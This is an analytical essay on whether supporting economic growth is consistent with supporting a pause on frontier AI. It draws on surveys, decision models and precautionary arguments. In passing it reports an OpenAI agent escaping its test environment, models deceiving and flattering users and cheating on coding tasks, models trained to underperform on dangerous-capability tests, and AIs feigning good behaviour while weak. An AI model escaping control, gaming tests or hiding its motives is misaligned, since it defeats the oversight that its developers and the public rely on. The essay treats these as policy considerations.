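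O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected that asking experts to put a probability on extinction hides how uncertain they are and crowds out other concerns. They invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take their own survey, which ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked for the one thing that worried them most about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 7% named jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control, which many safety advocates would count as part of the same worry as existential risk.

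These results are compatible with Grace's. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. But the 3% figure is a reason for advocates not to say that most AI researchers share their priorities. Of the respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which Bao and colleagues sorted people by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists saw both as high, roughly twice the share among the public.

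Opinion may have hardened since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The figure combines the two positions, so it can't show how many would support a moratorium.

These surveys show that one person can easily expect great benefits from AI and also fear that it will cause a catastrophe. A critic may find both attitudes in one advocate, but the combination is common among the people who build the technology. However, the surveys covered AI researchers rather than safety campaigners, and none of them measures whether a particular witness was honest with a committee.

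### Charging a coalition

An accelerationist can accept all this and still suspect that moderates make AI safety respectable by testifying about trust and growth, and that people who want a halt then draw on that respectability. The coalition would benefit even if every member were sincere. Shackel thought believers in one doctrine could cover for each other in this way.

The members also share more than a label. Landau-Taylor describes a network in which the same donors support many of the organisations and the same people move between them. Open Philanthropy gave about $15 million in 2024 to small AI policy groups, which offer activists a stable career. In 2023 it gave $10.5 million to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American government, to spend on AI governance at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. Matheny had long been involved in effective altruism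 and had researched existential risk.

Landau-Taylor also claims that most of the coalition considers a halt desirable but impractical. If so, many moderates share the radicals' goal and differ only about tactics, which is close to what accelerationists suspect. He gives no count or survey for this. Someone who thinks a halt is impractical may still sincerely work for something else, just as a person who would like to abolish all armies can honestly campaign for a limited arms treaty.

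Landau-Taylor's account of the money weakens the idea of a single goal. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn, a leading donor to the movement, was an early investor in DeepMind. Landau-Taylor's main complaint is that these people sped AI up more than anyone else did. A donor who helped build the leading AI companies and also paid for campaigns to regulate them was hardly carrying out a steady plan to stop AI, though they may have made a serious mistake.

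Shared money, staff and signatures are to be expected in a small field where people know one another, so critics need evidence that members divided up the roles on purpose or hid what they were doing.

| Type of link | Shows only overlap | Would show coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Money | One donor supports groups that disagree in public | A grant requires a group to keep quiet about wanting a halt |
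| Staff | People change jobs within the movement | The same people secretly run the campaign for mild rules and the campaign for a moratorium |
| Joint letters | Signers give their own, differing reasons | Organisers keep known supporters of a halt off the list so that the request looks moderate |
| Messages | Several groups use the same argument after a major event | A written plan gives growth arguments to some speakers and the demand for a halt to others |

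Most of the public evidence fits the middle column. The statement from Bourgon's institute that others "say the watered-down version" in public is more damaging, but it describes individuals who soften their own views. They could each be insincere without having coordinated.

When Nate Soares of the same institute complained that "Pacing the Frontier" was too mild, he showed that he disagreed with it, at least about tactics. But public disagreement is weaker evidence against coordination than it seems, because groups that had agreed to present a mild message and a harsh one would also argue in public. Internal emails or grant agreements could show whether the groups coordinated. Without them, a critic can reasonably say that the coalition benefits from having two messages, but not that its members planned it.

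A legislator may not need to decide whether she is hearing one speaker with two messages or a divided movement. Even if everyone is honest, shared funders and staff help her predict what the witness's allies will ask for next, which was Ball's concern. She can also ask which of those allies' proposals the witness opposes. A moderate who openly opposes the moratorium and explains why stops shielding it from criticism, though this puts some strain on her friendships.

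### Whether radicals help moderates

Activists sometimes defend extreme demands by saying these make milder ones look reasonable. Social scientists call this the radical flank effect. If it works here, a moratorium campaign could help people who only want testing and disclosure, and they would have a motive to encourage it.

Leicht doubts that the effect works in this case. It requires moderates who share the radicals' broad aims and propose gentler means, and he found none in Congress. Within hours of the announcement of Sanders's bill, moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected its whole premise, with phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First". Senator Elissa Slotkin had her own AI proposal, but it seemed to Leicht to address different problems.

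He also expects the demand to change as it moves towards the centre. A climate activist benefits when a moderate adopts a weaker measure, because almost any cut in emissions helps. But a moderate who borrows from the campaign against AI will probably take the popular message about jobs and leave out extinction, or adopt the one-sided pause that Leicht considers worse than none. Others may denounce the moratorium to show that their own bills are not against growth, in which case the radicals would have made "safety" harder to sell.

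This was an early judgment, based on the reaction to one bill. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed four months later, with a milder request that addresses the same fear. Its signers look rather like the moderates Leicht could not find, though they work in the industry, not the Senate. There is little basis for crediting Sanders with the letter, because Nolan links it to the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment.

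Even if Leicht is right, he has answered only half of the accelerationists' suspicion. They worry mainly that moderates help radicals by winning trust that a campaign for a halt can later use. The senators' reaction is mildly reassuring here too, since years of moderate testimony about safety and innovation did not make them more willing to accept a moratorium.

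## When wanting growth and wanting a pause are consistent

An advocate who tells senators that safety helps the economy and also signs a pause letter seems to contradict herself. Many AI researchers both hope for great benefits from AI and fear it, but widely held beliefs can still contradict each other. To show that her claims are compatible, the advocate needs a single rule for all technologies that favours speed for most and delay for frontier AI.

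### The same rule for batteries and superintelligence

Suppose a government can let developers build very powerful AI now or make them pause first. Let *V* be the value of a future in which the AI turns out well, and *d* the value of the growth, cures and other benefits that people miss during the pause. The probability of extinction is *p*₀ if developers build the AI now and *p*₁ if they build it after the pause. Extinction has a value of zero.

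On average, building now is worth (1 − *p*₀)*V* and waiting is worth (1 − *p*₁)(*V* − *d*). Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − *p*₁)(*V* − *d*) > (1 − *p*₀)*V*

which rearranges to

*p*₀ − *p*₁ > (1 − *p*₁)*d*/*V*

The left side is the risk that the pause removes. The right side is the value lost to the delay as a share of everything at stake, reduced slightly because the delay loses nothing if everyone dies anyway.

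In this example, *V* = 200, *d* = 5, building now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and a world that never builds advanced AI is worth 100.

| Choice | Risk of extinction from AI | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10% | 180 |
| Build after a pause that works well | 4% | 187.2 |
| Build after a pause that achieves little | 9% | 177.5 |
| Never build | 0% | 100 |

The pause's benefits and harms balance if it cuts the risk to about 7.7%. Two people who value growth equally can therefore disagree about the pause because they expect it to have different effects. Someone who expects it to cut the risk to 4% should support it, and someone who expects 9% should oppose it.

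A bad battery can't kill everyone, so for a new kind of battery both probabilities are zero and any delay is a loss under the rule. With these values, the rule favours speed for every technology whose extinction risk is below 2.5%, even if a delay would remove all of that risk. The rule leaves out ordinary harms, which can justify testing a battery or a drug before people use it. The advocate can apply the same rule to AI and needs only to believe that its risk is unusually large.

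In the example, supporting a pause also differs from supporting a permanent ban. Never building AI is better than building it now only if the risk exceeds 50%, so someone who puts the risk at 10% can support an effective pause and still think that giving up advanced AI for good would be a terrible mistake. She should also stop supporting pauses at some point. Once a first pause has cut the risk to 4%, a second one that sacrifices as much as the first is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 1.5%.

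This weakens the third premise of the charge, that anyone who wants to stop frontier AI wants less progress. Someone who wants a pause may want less progress for a while but expect more in the long run.

### What growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagined a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and adds a 1% chance of extinction. Jones showed that the society should keep running the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction.

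In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The growth rate divided by the risk is 10, so Americans should run the AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption. They will stop at some point because richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from another purchase.

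How soon the society stops the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. The society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it stops after four and a half years, becomes 57% richer and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, the society should never switch it on in either case.

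Jones then considered a single, permanent decision with a one-off risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting for three kinds of AI.

| γ | Growth rises to 10% | Growth rises to 10% and death rates halve | Consumption becomes infinite at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
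| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Jones considers values of γ above 1 more plausible, and if γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies very little risk because there is a limit to how much people can enjoy wealth. Longer lives justify far more risk because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as extinction. An accelerationist who talks about curing cancer therefore has a much better argument than one who talks about GDP.

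With γ at 2 and no medical gains, the 4.9% limit implies that a world without AI is about 95% as good as a world with it. Never building would then be worth 190 in the worked example instead of 100, and a permanent ban would be better than building now at a 10% risk. If AI also halves death rates, never building is worth only 142, and building now is better than the ban. Two people who value growth in the same way can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they expect different medical gains from AI.

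People who agree on all the facts can also want different things. Jones points out that people with low incomes gain more from extra consumption, so they have reason to accept more risk than the rich. The weight a society gives future generations matters too. For AI that brings infinite consumption but no medical gains, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight increases. If the same AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because future people would live longer too.

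These limits compare using AI with never using it, so they don't settle whether to pause. Jones says delay may be best for as long as it can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model to test this in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In one set of calculations, AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and a six-month pause lowers that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause makes people worse off in most cases. It helps only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either people discount the future very little or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%.

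The largest gain from pausing was 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses were around 0.4%. Houlden warned readers against taking the numbers too literally, and later found an error in a separate calculation of the best length for a pause. The corrected code still shows a benefit from pausing in some cases.

### Waiting in order to learn

A pause can be worth having even if it doesn't make AI safer, because people may learn during it whether AI is dangerous. Economists now call the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible step quasi-option value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considered decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness.

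OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. Suppose clearing it now is worth 200. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if its plants contain valuable genetic information and 60 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The average value of keeping it is 190, so a government that has to make a final decision today should clear the forest.

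But suppose that scientists will know the answer next year, and that clearing the forest then would be worth 140. The government can wait, then keep the forest if it is valuable and clear it if it isn't. Waiting is worth 230, the average of 320 and 140. Because of the chance to learn, that is 30 more than the best choice available today, so the government should leave the forest alone for a year even though it may well end up clearing it.

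This argument for pausing works only if the government is uncertain, the step is irreversible and waiting will teach it something. The OECD notes that a government gains nothing by delay if it can't resolve its uncertainty. Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where the planet keeps warming while governments wait for better science. With AI, people who die during a pause can't benefit from cures that come after it.

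Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible steps are always wrong. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended their idea against a critic and drew a distinction that is important for AI. Sometimes people can learn about a development without going ahead with it, as when biologists study a forest's plants, but sometimes they can learn only by going ahead, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. In the oil case, the wish to learn is a reason to drill, though perhaps only a little, since a few exploratory wells could be enough.

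The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). They modelled an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to start with few industries and add more as confidence grows.

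In the published example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. Twenty years without a disaster lowers the chance only to about 8%. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, the best policy takes about 40 years to bring it into every industry.

If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, the best policy takes almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly, partly because it would do more damage in a disaster and partly because its later benefits are so large that losing a few early ones matters less. The simple rule can give the same result. If *V* rises from 200 to 400 while *d* stays at 5, a pause needs to remove only about 1.1 percentage points of risk instead of 2.3. Someone who expects large benefits from AI may therefore have more reason to be careful with it, as long as the loss from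 each year of delay doesn't also grow much larger.

The result depends on how bad a disaster would be. Acemoglu and Lensman found that faster improvement is a reason to adopt a technology sooner if its possible damage is small compared with what it produces. In their model, a planner whose aims never change would therefore adopt some technologies quickly and delay others, which is the pattern critics find suspicious.

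Acemoglu also signed the 2023 pause letter, according to Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*. Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports slow adoption more directly than the letter's halt to training. One policy they suggest is keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a disaster looks unlikely. Still, it would be odd to accuse Acemoglu of pretending to care about growth, since he has published an explanation of how the two positions fit together.

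The economist Joshua Gans (2024) challenged the model's weakest assumption, that society learns about the dangers at the same speed no matter how little it uses the technology. He noted that economists usually worry that people adopt new technology too slowly, while those calling for a pause worry that people are adopting AI too quickly. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* in Economic Policy, Gans doubts that anyone can measure the effects of AI on jobs, schools or misinformation until people are using it. If the harm can be discovered only through use, that is a reason to adopt AI faster, at least where people can withdraw it again.

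Gans is persuasive about jobs and schools, but we can't learn about extinction by trial and error, so researchers should study that kind of danger in the laboratory. They can already test whether a model deceives its users, but they may need to build a stronger model to find out whether it can escape human control. That model would be the exploratory well, trained under tight security and not released. A pause on release would allow this experiment, but a pause on all training would prevent it.

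### Counting the people who die while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached opposite conclusions on this question, depending on whose lives he counts. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he counted everyone who might live if humanity spread to other galaxies. That future could last for billions of years, so he concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. In terms of the rule, *d*/*V* is almost zero for any pause people are likely to consider.

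In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, or about 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice is between building it now and never building it, building it now gives people longer lives on average unless the chance of extinction is above 97%. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a risky operation, and notes that 170,000 people die every day.

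A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom calculated how long a delay would be worthwhile if safety research keeps lowering the risk. In his basic model, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

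By this formula, if the starting risk is 10%, a delay is worthwhile only if the risk falls by at least about 20% a year. If the risk halves every year, the best delay is about a year and a half. If the starting risk is 50%, a delay is worthwhile if the risk falls by just over 2% a year, and a fall of 10% a year justifies waiting more than nine years. The 20% figure is close to the 23% of the risk that a pause has to remove to break even in the worked example. The two are close because *d* is 2.5% of *V*, and in Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting.

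However, that death rate is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over time, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At the real rate, a 10% risk would justify some delay if the risk fell by about 6% a year. Bostrom's model therefore makes short pauses look considerably more harmful than they are.

The most direct answer to Andreessen's complaint that slowing AI causes deaths is to count lives on both sides. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves about 80 million living people on average. About that many people die every sixteen months, but a sixteen-month delay would cause that many deaths only if superintelligence stopped all deaths the day it arrived. A pause that makes AI noticeably safer can easily save more people than die because of the delay, but one that doesn't make AI safer could cause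 tens of millions of deaths.

Bostrom favours moving quickly until developers have a system that is ready to use, then pausing for a few months or years before full release, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system is ready, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. His support for speed in the first stage therefore doesn't show that he wants a pause in the second.

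The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In the discussion of the paper on LessWrong, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter expected people to quote it in an "informal motte-and-bailey way". They would use a technically correct but narrow calculation to support a vague feeling that faster is better. (The commenter called the calculation the bailey, but it is the part that is easy to defend, so it is really the motte.)

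In a reply that appears to be his, Bostrom said he did not necessarily endorse counting only living people, but thought it worth working out what follows from doing so. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a lobbyist who quoted the 97% figure as Bostrom's considered view would be misusing it.

### Pauses that backfire

The cases so far assume that a pause lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. Some opponents think a pause would raise the risk. If they are right, the left side of the rule is negative, and a pause is not worthwhile however small its other downsides are.

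Critics of a pause argue that safety research needs powerful models to work on. Before 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to study and spent much of their time on theories that proved irrelevant. In 2023, critics said that freezing AI at the level of GPT-4 would bring back those conditions. The objection was fair at the time but is weaker now, because researchers in a pause today could study far more capable systems. It is still a good reason to pause later rather than earlier.

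Critics also worry that the end of a pause could bring a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Chips would keep improving while nobody trained larger models, and developers could then use all the extra computing power at once. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in a decade but only about 15% in six months. The objection therefore applies to long pauses, not to the six-month pause the 2023 letter proposed. A long pause could avoid some of the problem by also covering chips or by ending gradually.

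A third argument is that a pause would move development to less careful companies and countries. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from 10% to 4% if everyone obeyed it, but has a 30% chance of handing the lead to someone reckless, which would raise the risk to 20%. The average risk with the pause would be 8.8%, above the break-even point of 7.7%, so the pause would not be worth it. Leicht predicts that politicians would pass a one-sided pause, which is a reason to take that 30% chance seriously.

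Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. For instance, a national security exemption might push AI into military hands, or an early pause that seemed pointless might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. He also warns that a temporary pause could become permanent. He suggests that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may find its own reasons to wait.

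In the worked example, an effective pause is worth 187.2 if it ends and 100 if it never does. Building now is the better choice if the chance that the pause never ends is more than about 8%. An advocate of a temporary pause therefore has a strong reason of her own to insist on a believable way to end it.

Some kinds of pause are more likely to end than others. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. It is also likely to be short, since he thinks the leaders are only a few months ahead. A tightly enforced international ban would do more to stop reckless competitors, but it could also last indefinitely, because development could not continue in any country.

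### Guesses in, answers out

Nobody knows the true value of any number in the rule. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", yet when γ is 1, a 1% risk leads to 40 years of rapid growth and a 2% risk leads to switching the AI off at once. Bostrom's two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about delay because they count different people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a society that cares less about the future than the present might even accept that it will certainly go extinct later in return for faster growth now.

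The form of a model is also a choice. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than his table suggests.

So a legislator can't use these models to decide whether to pause, because anyone who wants a particular answer can find inputs that produce it. But a person's views are consistent if some set of inputs makes them all true together, and the worked example gives such a set for wanting both growth and a pause. The two views are therefore consistent even if the example's numbers are badly wrong.

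The rule also shows what someone must believe to hold a position. An accelerationist who accepts a 10% risk and rejects every pause must think that pauses would sacrifice very large benefits or that they would hardly reduce the risk. A critic can ask him which he believes and what evidence would change his mind. An advocate of a pause should be able to say how much she expects it to lower the risk and how anyone would know whether it had.

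### Pausing when the evidence arrives

A six-month pause that starts on a fixed date relies on a guess about what the risk will be by then. Under a conditional pause, officials can decide once they know more. A typical proposal requires developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to other computers and continuing to run there without human help. If the model can do, say, 80% of the tasks involved with 80% reliability, the developer has to stop and may continue only after showing that it can prevent the harm.

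This policy is close to what quasi-option value supports. Development continues while the evidence is reassuring, so little is lost by delaying, and it stops before an irreversible step. Safety researchers get stronger models to study than they would under an immediate halt. The policy should also be easier to pass, because most people can agree not to build a system that would be very dangerous, and no company has to give up anything it is already doing.

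Bostrom modelled a policy of this kind. The decision-maker starts out considering seven risk levels between 1% and 99% equally likely for the finished system. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Testing makes people better off on average than choosing a release date in advance, because they can release the system early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

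Tests like these separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but can't make much finer distinctions. A system with a 10% chance of killing everyone would pass a given test nine times out of ten, and one with a 20% chance eight times out of ten. As Bostrom notes, the tests are also useless unless the people in charge are willing to act on the results. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will be tempted to conclude that it passed.

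A conditional pause has other weaknesses. It is harder to explain than a ban, developers might train models to do badly on the tests, and the warning could come too late to act on. Governments often need years to negotiate a treaty, so they would have to prepare for a halt long before any test showed the need for one. That is a good argument for the tools that "Pacing the Frontier" requests, and someone who wants development to continue at full speed for now can accept it.

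However, a proposed conditional pause is an immediate halt if today's models already meet the condition for stopping, and a permanent ban if no evidence could satisfy the condition for starting again. Advocates can argue for either policy, but they shouldn't call it a conditional pause.

### Combinations that do conflict

Some combinations of claims can't all be true, whatever numbers anyone assumes. A critic who finds such a contradiction has a much stronger case than one who can point only to a pause letter and a speech about growth.

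- An advocate tells donors that AI has a 30% chance of causing extinction by 2040, then tells a committee that the chance is below 1%. If she means the same event in the same period and hasn't changed her mind, at least one statement misrepresents her view. The difference matters for policy too. With the values in the worked example, a 30% risk would justify a pause that removed a tenth of it, while a risk below 1% would justify no pause at all.

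- A campaigner assures legislators that a rule won't slow anything down, and tells supporters to back it because it will slow AI down. He could honestly say that the rule would slow the training of the largest models and leave the rest of the economy alone. He could also say that it would slow AI now and speed up progress later. But he can't promise that it will have no effect on speed when that effect is his reason for wanting it.

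- An advocate says that a pause would cost almost nothing, because existing AI can already provide nearly all the benefits. In an appeal for research funding, she says that only much more powerful AI can cure the major diseases, and that it would do so within a few years. She is using a small *d* in one argument and a large one in the other.

- A researcher wants a pause so that scientists can find out whether stronger AI is safe, but also maintains that nobody can learn this without building it. The second claim removes the reason for the first. She would have to argue that the pause has some other benefit, such as time to write laws, or ask for a pause on release that lets the experiments go ahead.

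- A campaigner calls a halt temporary but rejects every condition for ending it that anyone proposes, including ones she suggested earlier. Strict conditions are compatible with wanting a temporary halt. If no possible evidence would be enough for her, she wants a permanent one.

- An opponent of a pause says that it would be useless, because other countries would build the same AI just as quickly, and also that it would kill millions of people by delaying cures. If the AI arrives at the same time anyway, so do most of its cures. He could avoid the conflict by arguing that the other countries would be somewhat slower or would keep the cures to themselves, but then he would have to admit that a pause can buy some time.

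## Whether advanced AI can be an exception among technologies

An advocate who wants both growth and a pause on AI can be consistent and still be guilty of special pleading, exempting one case from a standard without a good reason. Someone who disliked AI companies could raise her estimate of the danger until the decision rule justified stopping them. Anyone assessing the charge therefore has to ask why the advocate thinks AI is so dangerous, and whether she would treat another technology the same way for the same reason.

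### Gambling with everyone's life

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt, answer this in *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They support nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), enhancing human intelligence, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. They would let informed customers risk their own lives on a dangerous invention. They even approve of some technologies that hurt bystanders. For example, they think industrialisation made the world better off, even though coal smoke gave Londoners lung cancer.

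They treat superintelligence as an exception because of "scope". They distinguish between gambling with your own life, your customers' lives, bystanders' lives and the survival of the species. They add that AI researchers understand their field poorly and are very unlikely to succeed.

This reason could apply to other technologies, and the coal example suggests that they aren't squeamish about harm. They expect many of their readers to dislike some of these positions, so they probably didn't choose the list to please anyone.

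But coal also shows how hard it can be to judge scope. Someone applying the test in 1850 would have called the harm local because the smoke stayed near the chimneys, but the carbon dioxide from coal has helped to warm the whole planet.

Their support for enhancing human intelligence raises another difficulty. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. They point out that after many generations of genetic enhancement, the enhanced people could easily defeat everyone else. The whole species would be at stake in that case too.

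Yudkowsky and Soares need a further reason to treat the two cases differently, and theirs is that current training methods will produce AIs with motives very unlike ours. Their exception therefore depends at least as much on the odds of disaster as on its scope, and their critics dispute the odds.

### Whether "technology" predicts anything

Many accelerationists argue that people feared earlier inventions, most of which turned out well, so the fear of AI is probably mistaken too. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for an AI pause, rejects this reasoning in *The “technology” bucket error* (2023), although she thinks technological progress as a whole has been worth the harm it caused.

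A "bucket error" means treating several separate things as one. Anna Salamon, who coined the term, gave the example of a girl who wants to be a writer and refuses to admit that she misspelled a word, because she thinks being a writer means spelling correctly. Elmore thinks people make the same kind of mistake about "technology", which includes ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses. These have so little in common that the good record of some is little evidence about the others. She adds that enthusiasts tend to leave nuclear and chemical weapons out of the record by calling them weapons instead of technology.

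AI is a technology, but Elmore thinks "weapon" or "alien mind" would describe it just as accurately, and people would forecast differently depending on which label they used. She would rather reason about the details of AI, or use much narrower comparisons. When people tell her that the world has never ended before, she replies that it has ended for most species, and that if it had ended for humans, nobody would be alive to observe it.

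Supporters of genetically modified crops have used a similar argument to resist restrictions. Giovanni Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, argued that nobody can say what all "genetically modified organisms" have in common. The same is true of "AI", which covers both spam filters and systems that might one day outthink everyone. Anyone who accepts Elmore's argument should be equally wary of sweeping claims about the dangers of AI.

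Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, replied to Elmore in 2023, two years before the essay on Yudkowsky and Soares. He mostly agreed with her. He wrote that nobody can use "technology is good" as a premise to work out what AI will do, and that following it as a religious rule would be absurd. But he defended it as a presumption that strong evidence can override. He compared it to his presumption that lying is bad, which is usually true and reminds him that he needs strong evidence when a particular lie seems like a good idea, though he doesn't think all lies are alike. He also suspected that many people, perhaps most, are too pessimistic about new technology while happily using whatever was new a decade ago, and that this bias affects how they see AI.

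Elmore asked Barnett why he didn't already see AI as an exception. He answered that AI could make people extremely wealthy and cure ageing. He was concerned about severe misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people don't want, but he did not expect it by default. He had seen no good argument that companies with ordinary commercial incentives would cause a catastrophe.

Another commenter, Julian Hazell, pointed out that AI could have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 90% chance of creating an amazing world. AI would then fit the general trend of technology being good, but the risk would still be far too high, because the stakes are so high and changing course would be so hard. Barnett agreed that the risk was much too high, and said he supported safety research and careful regulation. He objected only to calling AI an exception to the rule that technology is good, since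 in the most probable scenario it "may well be the best technology ever".

Barnett and Hazell hardly disagree. An "exception" can mean a technology that will probably turn out badly, or one that needs unusual precautions even though it will probably turn out well. Barnett denies only that AI will probably turn out badly. An advocate of a pause needs to show only that AI requires unusual precautions, so evidence that it will probably benefit people is not enough to refute the case for a pause.

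In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that, as a general rule of safety, the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. No airline would fly a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, even though the flight would probably go well.

However, an airline can calculate the chance of a crash from records, and no such records exist for extinction from AI. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the same contrast using the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to show that about 36 in 100 children died before age six. Hazell's argument is sound if the risk is about 10%, but that figure is a judgement.

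### Judging AI by its class

An accelerationist can reply that the lack of a track record is the reason to judge AI by the broad class of technologies, since more examples usually make for a better estimate. On this view, someone who instead compares AI with a self-replicating biological weapon has already assumed that AI is dangerous.

Suppose there have been 1,000 important technologies and none has wiped out humanity. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary success to the record. This gives the next technology a 1 in 1,002 chance of causing extinction, or about 0.1%. With the values in the earlier worked example, that risk is too low to justify the pause.

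But this calculation treats AI as a random draw from the thousand. An insurer who knows only a man's age can use the average death rate for men of that age, but that rate is no longer a good estimate once the insurer learns that he defuses bombs for a living. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and nobody designed any of the other technologies to outthink people. The broad class is a reasonable place to start, but how far to move from it depends on the evidence about AI itself.

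Barnett and colleagues think the evidence favours treating AI like other technologies. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables, and that the few real incidents Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as chatbots flattering users and a model cheating on coding tasks, show human vices rather than alien motives. Engineers made cars and planes safer by releasing them and fixing problems as they appeared. Barnett and colleagues argue that OpenAI made its language models far more controllable in the same way.

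Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method stops working once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, so developers will have only one try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AIs can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't wipe out humanity.

The OpenAI agent that escaped from a closed test environment in 2026 seems to belong to this middle period. The company was able to pause its work afterwards, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But developers can fix only the problems they notice, and an AI with bad motives might behave well while it was too weak to win. Good behaviour by today's models is therefore weaker evidence of good motives than it looks. Whether an AI's motives are alien also matters less than the three suggest, because a superintelligence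 with ordinary human vices could be very dangerous.

### Taleb's criterion

A criterion devised for other technologies can help show whether the case for making AI an exception is special pleading. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) offer one, without mentioning AI, in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Nassim Taleb is a former trader who writes about rare, extreme events, and Rupert Read is a philosopher.

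Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that every choice carries some risk, so the principle "forbids action, inaction, and everything in between" (quoted in *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*). Taleb and his co-authors try to avoid this problem by limiting the principle to "ruin", harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. For everything else, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

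They argue that small risks of ruin add up. If each gamble has a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of at least one ruin in *n* independent gambles is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

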